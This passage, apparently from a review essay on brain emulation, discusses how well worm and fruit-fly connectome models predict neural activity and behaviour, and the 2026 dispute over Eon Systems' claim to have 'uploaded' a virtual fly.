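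To find out how much these signals matter, Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release the contents of dense-core vesicles normally. In these worms, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still poorly. For example, the neuron RID has few and weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron called URX, ADL and AWB. All three, which have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces, responded strongly in the original worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants.

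The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons with a reliable connection in the original worms and reliably none in the mutants. They consider this a minimum, because a pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them would not be counted. Neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slowly changing how a circuit responds, but some of these signals acted in less than a second, and they sometimes did the same job as an ordinary synapse.

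These results support Mandelbaum's argument that a connectome alone is not enough, although a modeller could in principle add a link wherever one cell releases a neuropeptide and another has the receptor for it. Extrasynaptic signals may matter less in larger animals. They depend on diffusion, which is quick over the short distances in a worm, and Randi and colleagues suggest that a mammal's larger brain might limit the signals' speed, strength or reach.

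### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They would use optogenetics to control some neurons with light while recording the others, repeat this in a very large number of experiments on many worms, and train a model on the combined data. They hope the model could then simulate the worm's full range of behaviour.

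Recordings without stimulation would not be enough. In *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, Kording calls using such recordings to infer how neurons influence each other "generally ill-posed", meaning the data do not determine a single answer.

The atlas by Randi and colleagues covers part of this plan, but they activated only one neuron at a time. A neuron might respond to two inputs together but not to either one alone. The 188 neurons in the head form 17,578 pairs, and testing each pair once, at one test every 30 seconds, would take about 146 hours. Responses also vary from trial to trial, so researchers would have to repeat every test many times. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project expects to need thousands of hours of experiments and has not published a budget.

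The plan also depends on combining data from different worms, which should work if their neurons behave alike despite the differences in wiring. But Randi and colleagues found that responses varied between trials and animals in size, timing, and sometimes in whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. A model trained on averaged data might not behave like any actual worm.

### If not a worm, then not a person?

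Sceptics argue that if scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still cannot produce a convincing digital worm, they have little hope of copying a human brain, which has almost 300 million times as many neurons.

Supporters reply that few people have seriously tried. Schons considers the existing worm models remarkable given how little funding they received. OpenWorm's dependence on volunteers supports him, but a better-funded project in the 1990s would probably also have failed, because nobody could yet make the necessary measurements. Biologists first used optogenetics in the worm in 2005, and in 2021 they published the colour-labelling system that lets them identify almost every neuron. For most of the time since 1986, researchers had a wiring diagram but no practical way to find out what the connections did, so the period was not really one of failed attempts at emulation.

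The missing measurements are a better explanation than the missing money, but if they are the reason, the sceptics are partly right. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on brain emulation, concludes from the worm that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

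Another reply is that the worm is unusual. Most of its neurons probably do not spike. Their voltage rises and falls gradually, and their signals vary with it. A simple model may work better for neurons that do spike, because it only has to get the timing of the spikes right. The worm also relies especially heavily on signals outside its synapses. These differences are a fair reason not to assume that wiring will be equally uninformative in other animals, but they also make a successful digital worm weaker evidence that the same methods could work for a human brain.

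The history of attempts to emulate the worm suggests that forecasts based on the price of computing, like those in the 2008 roadmap, could set the date for emulation far too early. It gives no reason to think emulation is impossible, since nobody has yet built a model from the measurements that Haspel and colleagues propose to collect.

Supporters face a harder problem with humans, because nobody could activate every neuron in a living person's brain one by one. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that researchers can instead use small animals to find general rules for predicting what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then apply those rules to a scan of a larger brain. If researchers can't find such rules even in the worm, where they can check every prediction, they probably won't be able to turn a scan of a human brain into a working model.

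## The fruit fly: how much behaviour the wiring alone predicts

The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 460 times as many neurons as the roundworm's whole nervous system. Flies walk, fly, court mates and form long-term memories. The worm's wiring diagram predicted poorly how its neurons respond to each other. A very simple model built from the fly's wiring has correctly predicted many of the neurons that drive two reflexes, although the tests were less demanding than those for the worm.

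### The two connectomes

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, October 2024) presents FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain. It maps 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in a seven-day-old female (54.5 million synapses according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*). The team used 21 million electron microscope images (Neuroscience News, *First Full Brain Map of Adult Fruit Fly Created*). Proofreading the software's reconstruction took 33 person-years, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Another program predicted from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Modellers need this because it suggests whether a neuron excites or inhibits the cells it connects to.

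The second map covers a male fly's brain and its ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and the journal *Cell* published the final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, in September 2026. The map has about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that led the work. The researchers ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years.

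Even this map is complete for neurons but not for connections. Software detected 312 million sites where a neuron receives a signal, but only 40.1% of the connections join two proofread neurons. The rest have at least one end on a fragment that nobody has attached to a proofread neuron. This is probably why *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives a total of only 125 million connections.

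The nerve cord contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. FlyWire stops at the neck, so a model based on it cannot trace a command to a leg muscle. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) maps a female fly's brain and cord, and counts about 1,300 neurons that carry signals down through the neck and 1,800 that carry them up. The wiring also suggests that the strongest influences on motor neurons mostly come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. If so, local loops largely control each leg while the brain coordinates them, and a model without the cord lacks much of the control system. Including the cord lets modellers connect a simulated brain to a virtual body more realistically.

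### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire into a running model. They tested it mainly on feeding because FlyWire contains the whole feeding circuit. The taste neurons and the motor neurons of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart, both connect directly to the brain. The model has only 127,400 neurons because it uses an earlier version of the map. Most of the missing cells are photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

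Each model neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Between spikes, neuron i follows two equations:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage, and gᵢ represents the input it has recently received. The first equation pulls the voltage towards V_rest + gᵢ, and the second makes the input fade. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, returns to its resting voltage and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

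When neuron j fires, it changes the input gᵢ of each neuron it connects to, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The size of the change is the weight of the connection:

wⱼᵢ = sⱼ × nⱼᵢ × W

The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, nⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from j to i, and W is a constant, 0.275 millivolts, for the entire brain. Neurons predicted to release GABA or glutamate count as inhibitory, and all others count as excitatory.

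Every neuron in the model has the same resting voltage (−52 millivolts), firing threshold (−45 millivolts) and time constants (20 milliseconds for the voltage, T, and 5 for the input, τ). If a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses, its input jumps by 27.5 millivolts but fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it would take two such spikes arriving together.

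Shiu and colleagues took all these values except W from earlier research. They set W so that a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, which a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar.

### From sugar to the proboscis

To simulate a taste of sugar, the researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire randomly at a chosen average rate and let the activity spread for one second. At 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons in the model responded. At 200 spikes a second, 455 did, including MN9 and several other proboscis motor neurons.

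MN9's response is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had set W to produce it. But the model also predicted that sugar on one side would activate the opposite MN9 more strongly, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food. W is the same on both sides of the brain, so it could not have produced this difference by itself. The response also depends on the actual wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the weights were correct.

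To find the neurons that carry the signal, they then activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons on its own to see whether MN9 would fire, and silenced each one while the sugar-sensing neurons were active. In the model, 47 sugar-responsive neurons could activate MN9. Of these, 14 were also necessary, meaning that silencing any one of them reduced MN9's firing by at least 20%.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9. A fly's normal response to sugar depends on five of the ten types, and the model identified three of those.

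The two neuron types that failed to activate MN9 show some of the model's limits. Phantom neurons inhibit Scapula neurons, which inhibit Roundup neurons, which help to activate MN9. In a living fly, activating Phantom may therefore free Roundup to fire. But no neuron in the model fires without input, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing. The other type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Disrupting a gene needed to process neuropeptides in these cells made flies behave as they do when Usnea is silent.

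### Tests on live flies and the 91% and 95% figures

In the largest new test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did.

The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of the accuracy figure people sometimes quote for it. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the types do not move the proboscis. Always guessing "no movement" would have been right about 92 types, or 87%. The model is still much more useful than that guess, since it correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type.

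The 91% figure covers all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, including 106 from this test. Accuracy on the other 58 is 84%. These percentages refer to specific predictions about feeding and grooming, such as whether a neuron responds or a fly extends its proboscis. They don't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

Some of the individual predictions are better evidence than the totals. Neuroscientists had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead inhibit MN9, but not enough to stop a response to strong sugar. Experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions. However, the model predicts this inhibition only if glutamate is treated as inhibitory, and glutamate can either excite or inhibit fly neurons.

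Grooming was a more independent test, because the researchers had tuned W on feeding. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, which helps trigger grooming. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from live flies showed the same. Synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it, since the first makes 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the second makes 78. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, which could explain its weaker effect, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

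The exact value of W does not seem to matter much. Raising or lowering it by 30% left accuracy at 88% or 85%, after the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate.

These results look much better than those from the worm. The worm's unusual biology may explain part of the difference, but Randi and colleagues also set a harder test, because they compared the predicted and measured sizes of neurons' responses. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron or muscle would respond at all, and they warn that their model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

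### Adding a task to the wiring

Modellers can use knowledge of what a circuit does to estimate the neuron properties they cannot measure, instead of giving every neuron the same ones. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections based on the connectome. The model neurons do not spike, because many real neurons in this part of the brain don't. Each has a voltage that leaks away over time, and above a threshold it sends a signal in proportion to that voltage.

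The wiring in this region repeats almost regularly across the eye, so the researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share properties. This left 734 numbers to estimate: a resting voltage and a time constant for each type of neuron, and a synaptic strength for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

They found values for these numbers by training the model, like an artificial neural network, to estimate the direction and speed of movement in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity. A small additional network translated the model's activity into an estimate of motion, but it received only one moment of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

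Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Neuroscientists already knew whether each of 32 neuron types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer. The models' median prediction was right for all 32 types, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, that detect the direction of movement.

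The researchers then removed parts of the method and found that the detailed wiring and training on the task were both necessary for accurate predictions. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted responses to brightening and dimming well, but predicted responses to the direction of movement poorly. When the model included only which types of neuron connect to which, training did not produce accurate predictions.

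### One connectome, many possible brains

Even with both, the 50 models did not all work the same way. One type of neuron, T4c, responds to upward movement in real flies. In some trained models it did too, but in others it responded to downward movement or had no preferred direction. The three groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct models performed only slightly better. Between the upward and downward models, two other types of neuron, Mi4 and Mi9, swapped their responses to brightening and dimming.

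The same wiring can produce different behaviour, so a connectome doesn't fully determine how a brain's activity changes over time. Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from an excitatory cell and ten from an inhibitory one. If each excitatory synapse has strength a and each inhibitory synapse has strength b, the total input when both cells fire is 10a − 10b. The neuron may fire if a is larger than b, but not if b is larger. Both cases look the same on a map that shows ten synapses of each kind. The speeds of the two signals also matter, since inhibition that arrives late may not prevent a spike.

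Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem mathematically. They used an artificial "teacher" network to represent a real nervous system and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. Both had the same connections, but their neurons and synapses had different properties. They found that the connectome often did not determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task. The student could learn the task while its neurons behaved differently from the teacher's.

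But recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, according to a summary of their work on the seminar site World Wide (2024), and their theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record. In the fly's visual system, for example, Lappalainen and colleagues found that when they kept only the models in which T4c had the correct preferred direction, Mi4 and Mi9 were also correct, so recording one type of neuron provided information about two others.

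Lappalainen and colleagues also found that sparse wiring makes neural activity easier to predict, because each missing connection is one less strength to estimate. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of individual neurons from the connections and the task. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When they also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

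A brain model could match every available recording and still go wrong in a situation that nobody had recorded. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes model neurons that have very different internal properties but behave alike in isolation. When something disturbs them, they can respond in different and unpredictable ways.

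### What the models omit, and the problem with mammals

Neither fly model can learn while it runs. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, the connection strengths never change, so a simulated fly could not learn to associate a smell with food. Lappalainen and colleagues adjust the strengths in their model during training, but they do this to find missing values, not to imitate how a fly learns.

The Shiu model also has no internal states such as hunger. In real flies, hunger changes the responses of sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to. The model includes the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, about 7% of the total, but represents them as ordinary excitatory neurons.

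The model also ignores the shape of neurons. In a real neuron, a synapse's effect can depend on its location and on which nearby synapses are active, but the model just adds all the inputs together. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that this simplification limits such models to predictions about populations of neurons. That seems too strict, given the successful predictions about MN9 and aBN1, but the simplification is a good reason to doubt the model's finer details. The review also notes that the strength of a connection between two neurons may not be proportional to its number of synapses, although the weight rule assumes it is.

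Some of these omissions may matter less for a feeding reflex than for most of what a mammal does. Mineault points out that fly brains are highly stereotyped and that their wiring drives function, while learning drives much of the function of the mammalian cortex. The male connectome supports the claim that fly brains are stereotyped, since Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of its neurons to a cell type in an earlier map. Both models were also tested on circuits that evolution has probably shaped to work in much the same way in every fly. But flies also learn, and success with feeding, grooming and motion detection does not show that the same methods would reproduce a fly's memories.

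This is a particular problem for the method of Lappalainen and colleagues, which depends on neurons of the same type having the same properties. When they merged their cell types into broad excitatory, inhibitory and mixed groups, the predictions became about as poor as those from random values. In a mammal's cortex, two neurons of the same type may have learned different things, so even a detailed list of cell types might not be enough. It would also be harder to choose a training task. Detecting movement reasonably describes what part of the fly's visual system does, but no equally simple task describes what a brain region that stores one animal's memories does.

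Learning might still leave traces that a map can show, such as extra synapses between two cells. If researchers could estimate the strength of each connection from these traces, they might not need to assume that neurons of the same type are alike. The experiment with handwritten digits suggests that even rough estimates could help a lot, although those networks were far simpler than a mammal's brain.

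## The virtual fly of 2026 and the dispute over whether a brain was uploaded

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fruit fly with a simulated brain. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself when virtual dust collects on it, then walks on and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The company's chief executive went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), describing the result as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

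Andregg did not explain the 91% figure. The same number appears in the 2024 tests by Shiu and colleagues, whose brain model Eon used, and Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. Those tests used the brain model without a body, so if the figure comes from them, it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

The posts reached millions of people. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Many neuroscientists objected, mostly because they doubted that the copied wiring produced much of what viewers saw.

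### From a taste of sugar to a step

Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the fly as a combination of existing parts. The brain is the leaky integrate-and-fire model by Shiu and colleagues, and the motion-detection model by Lappalainen and colleagues handles vision. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints. The physics program MuJoCo calculates the forces on it.

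These parts run in a loop. When one of the virtual fly's legs touches sugar, for example, Eon's software activates the matching taste neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. It then reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, converts it into commands such as "turn left", and passes these to controllers that move the joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again. A spike in the brain model takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron, so activity can cross at most eight synapses between updates. Eon acknowledges that this may be too slow for some behaviours.

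Most of the chosen neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord. DNa01 and DNa02 steer the fly, oDN1 sets its forward speed, and antennal descending neurons trigger grooming. For feeding, Eon reads MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. A real fly has far more descending neurons. They work in groups, and some activate many others.

The links in the loop come from very different kinds of evidence:

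| Link | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | Measured with electron microscopes |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Predicted by software from the images |
| Properties of the visual neurons | Learned by training on a motion task |
| Shape of the body | Measured with an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Which neurons sense sugar or dust | Earlier experiments on flies |
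| How strongly sugar or dust activates them | Set by hand |
| Which neurons command turning, walking, grooming and feeding | Earlier experiments on flies |
| How much their activity changes the movement | Set by hand |
| How the legs carry out a command to walk | Learned by imitating real flies |

Eon describes the hand-set values as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". They are used at both points where the brain connects to the body, so the measured wiring alone never links a sensation to a movement.

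In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope. Eon simulated none of them, since the FlyWire map stops at the neck. The trained controllers coordinate the legs instead. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating its engine. The comparison is reasonable, but the controllers would also make the virtual fly walk if the same commands came from something other than a brain model.

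Eon feeds the visual model's activity into the brain model, but calls it "decorative" because it does not yet substantially influence what the fly does. In the brain model, activating neurons that detect an approaching object also activates neurons that trigger escape, but Eon had not connected these to the body. The video nevertheless shows the visual activity prominently beside the walking fly, so a viewer could easily assume it was guiding the fly.

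Published accounts differ on how Eon connected the brain model to the body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. Eon describes hand-set mappings and controllers trained by imitation, and mentions reinforcement learning only as an alternative and as the method behind a body model it did not use. The accounts could partly agree about the controllers, because researchers can use reinforcement learning to train imitation, but they can't both be right about the mappings. The Decoder noted that Eon had released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders could not check how the connection worked.

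### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd virtual animal. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) used the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* to control the body of a fly.

The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and trunk and how these angles are changing. The researchers fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of whether a neuron normally senses touch or chemicals. Activity then spread through a model of the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. Finally, an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs.

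The team trained only this last network, using deep reinforcement learning to make it reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies, and left the worm's connections unchanged. The simulated animal walks with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although worms have no legs and have fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

The result matters because evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For lifelike walking, the relevant ratio is

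L = P(lifelike walking | faithful brain model) / P(lifelike walking | unfaithful brain model)

If L is close to 1, seeing the animal walk provides almost no evidence that its brain model is faithful. Training makes walking more likely whether or not the brain model is faithful, because it rewards the right movement regardless of what the brain model is doing. Brunton and colleagues say their chimera is not an emulation, because they think the parts of an emulation must keep their biological meaning.

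Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, because it only provides varied activity for the trained network to use, but they did not test this. In eLife's public reviews of *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer asked them to run the model with a shuffled connectome and with a random network. Two others noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the model might have used a rhythm generated by the worm's own circuits. One of these two suspected that visual navigation would be harder to produce in this way. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to signals from the stepping legs. The reviewers' doubts limit how far the result extends to other behaviours, but even if the rhythm did come from the worm's circuits, the model would not be a faithful copy of a fly's brain. eLife's editors called the evidence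 for the basic claim "solid" and published an unrevised version of the paper in August 2026.

The experiment does not reproduce Eon's method, since Eon says nobody trained a network to translate its brain model's activity into commands. But trained controllers also produce the steps in Eon's fly. The Preserving Hope essay argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and give much the same video. It also points to a published NeuroMechFly demonstration that looks remarkably similar and involves no connectome.

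None of this shows that Eon's brain model is wrong. The best evidence for it is still the experiments on live flies that Shiu and colleagues reported in 2024, and the video adds very little.

### Eon's defence and the critics' demands

Andregg said in his original announcement that the fly could not form long-term memories, and that Eon could not trace the motor neurons to the muscles because nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped. According to the technical account, which describes the fly as a research and demonstration platform, the results also do not prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

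Andregg, who also claims that the fly is conscious in a limited sense, stood by the word "uploaded" when The Verge put the criticism to him. He conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica", compared it to a start-up's minimum viable product, and said that uploading comes in "different levels". Shiu conceded more, telling The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". "Embodied model" is the better description, because a digital twin is normally fitted to recordings of a brain's activity.

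Andregg is right that faithfulness comes in degrees. Eon's brain model also comes fairly close to the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation. But it gives every neuron the same properties, apart from whether it excites or inhibits other neurons, so it arguably lacks the diverse cell types they require.

The word "upload" suggests much more than that minimum. The Preserving Hope essay argues that an uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original could, including respond to new situations as the original would have. It adds that if a partial copy counts, the model by Shiu and colleagues was already an upload before Eon gave it a body. The philosopher Jonathan Birch told The Verge that nobody should ever speak of an "uploaded animal", because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal.

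Other critics wanted evidence they could check. Shahab Bakhtiari, who studies neuroscience and AI at the University of Montreal, expected a technical report with enough detail about the code and simulated environment for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, observed that "the fly does not fly" and wanted Eon to compare it with real data on clearly defined measures.

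Some of the criticism was overstated. The model crudely represents neurotransmitters and connection strengths in the sign and weight of each connection, but Aran Nayebi, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that it lacked both.

A more basic objection concerns what Eon chose to demonstrate. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking routines can turn even badly timed signals into a normal step, hiding the brain model's errors. The organisation, which promotes research on brain emulation, calls this a "puppet effect". It also suspects that the virtual environment was so simple that only one action was correct at each moment. If so, nobody could tell whether the brain model was selecting an action or the set-up left it no alternative.

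### What happens when the wiring is scrambled

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's was. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wiring matters in a different virtual fly. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, they trained a network with the connections of a fly's brain to control the same body model that Brunton and colleagues used.

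The network has one unit for each neuron, and the synapse counts fix how strongly the units influence one another. Training sets the rest, including a list of numbers describing each neuron, a shared rule for updating the neurons, and the networks that translate sensory signals into brain activity and brain activity into movement. The model first learned to imitate an artificial network that could already control walking and flight, then improved through reinforcement learning.

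Jin and colleagues trained three alternatives to the connectome model in the same way. The first was the fly's connectome with its connections shuffled, so that each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. The second was a completely random graph, and the third was an ordinary artificial neural network with more adjustable numbers than the connectome model. In the sharpest turns, the fly's direction was off by an average of 8.3 degrees with the real wiring, 13.6 with the shuffled wiring, 13.9 with the ordinary network and 125.4 with the random graph.

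The real wiring clearly helped. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the shuffled and random versions ignored the strengths and signs of connections, but the real wiring still did better when the researchers removed that information from it too. So Turaga's suspicion is probably too strong if it means wiring makes no difference to how well a trained fly moves.

Better movement is not evidence that the model reproduces the brain faithfully, however. When walking straight ahead at 3 centimetres per second, the shuffled version was off by 7.8 degrees and the real one by 5.6, a difference a viewer could easily miss in a video. The model also treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues' successful prediction about the Ir94e taste neurons depended on treating it as inhibitory. At least one of the two models must have the wrong sign for many connections, yet each works well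 on its own test. A connectome may be a good starting point for training a controller even if the trained network's activity differs from a fly's.

### Flies playing computer games

A second wave of virtual flies followed in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's connectome, which includes the nerve cord. Programmers linked the connectome to the games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, and to a robot. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) also lists parallel parking and Bitcoin trading. A master's student made the Minecraft fly in two days with the AI model GPT-6, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元).

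Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. One had the fly play Beat Saber, a game in which a player slices blocks in time with music. Its programmer said that it was overtrained on one track and did not work on others, so the fly was hardly using what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as Brunton and colleagues had done, or let training change the connections themselves. Mineault likes these projects as a way to interest the public in neuroscience, but says that in them "the connectome is beside the point". He thinks getting a complete loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem, even with the nerve cord's wiring available.

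### The Janelia-led model

In November 2026, researchers led from Janelia presented an attempt to build such a loop at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu [许], 2026), a report in China Science Daily, describes how they reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and connected it to a map of the nerve cord. They linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals.

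The new model uses anatomical connections between particular neurons and muscles in place of the part of Eon's fly that was set by hand. The researchers then used machine learning to help work out how the neurons behave, extending the method that Lappalainen and colleagues had used for vision. Mason McGill, who presented the new model, also worked on the vision model.

When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons that help adjust gait became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies making similar movements. When they activated these neurons while the virtual fly was walking forwards, it turned left or right.

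The first test is more informative than a video of walking because it compares activity inside the model with activity inside a fly. The second shows that the neurons influence the movement and are not just active while it happens. Eon's fly also turns when DNa01 and DNa02 become active, but only because Eon programmed it to. In the Janelia-led model, the signal has to pass through the nerve cord's wiring to reach the muscles.

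The evidence is still preliminary. The team had presented the model at a conference but had not released it or published a peer-reviewed paper. Xu gives no figure for how closely the patterns matched and mentions no comparison with shuffled wiring. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist at Oregon Health & Science University who helped build the fly connectome, called the approach very promising and said she looked forward to trying the model.

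### Telling an emulation from a puppet

One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how the team could have discovered that its model was meaningless without knowing from the start. The team could have begun by replacing the model's brain. Someone could test Eon's fly the same way, replacing the connectome in turn with shuffled wiring, a random network and the short script, while keeping everything else the same and giving each version equal training if any is involved. If the fly behaves just as well, the connectome is not responsible for the behaviour. If it behaves worse, the wiring contributes something, though the results of Jin and colleagues suggest that this does not show the wiring plays the same role in a living fly.

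The next test is whether activity inside the model matches activity inside the animal. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes judging an emulation by this match instead of by success at a task, and checking it both when the fly is idle and when it is active. The fly's internal compass would be a good place to look. It is a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves as the animal turns, tracking its direction. If the same patch appeared in a virtual fly that nobody had trained to produce it, and followed the fly's turns correctly, it would be difficult to attribute to the body's controllers. The model need only match a real fly as closely as real flies match each other.

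Researchers can also silence or activate the same type of neuron in the model and in a living fly, and see whether the same things change. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding. A test of a whole virtual fly would have to cover many more behaviours, and the modellers should publish their predictions before the experiments so that they can't adjust the model to fit the results.

A faithful copy should also behave like the real animal in situations that weren't used to build the model. For example, it should respond to food differently when hungry, and choose between food and escape when both matter. Eon's fly has no hunger, and its demonstration did not include a choice between food and escape.

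Even a model that passed all these tests might copy flies in general rather than one particular fly. To show that they had copied an individual, researchers could teach one fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and check whether the copy avoided that smell while copies of untrained flies did not. Eon's fly could not be a copy of one animal in this sense, because it combines the wiring of one fly, the body of another, and behaviour learned from still others.

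## The mouse: scaling from a cubic millimetre to a mammalian brain

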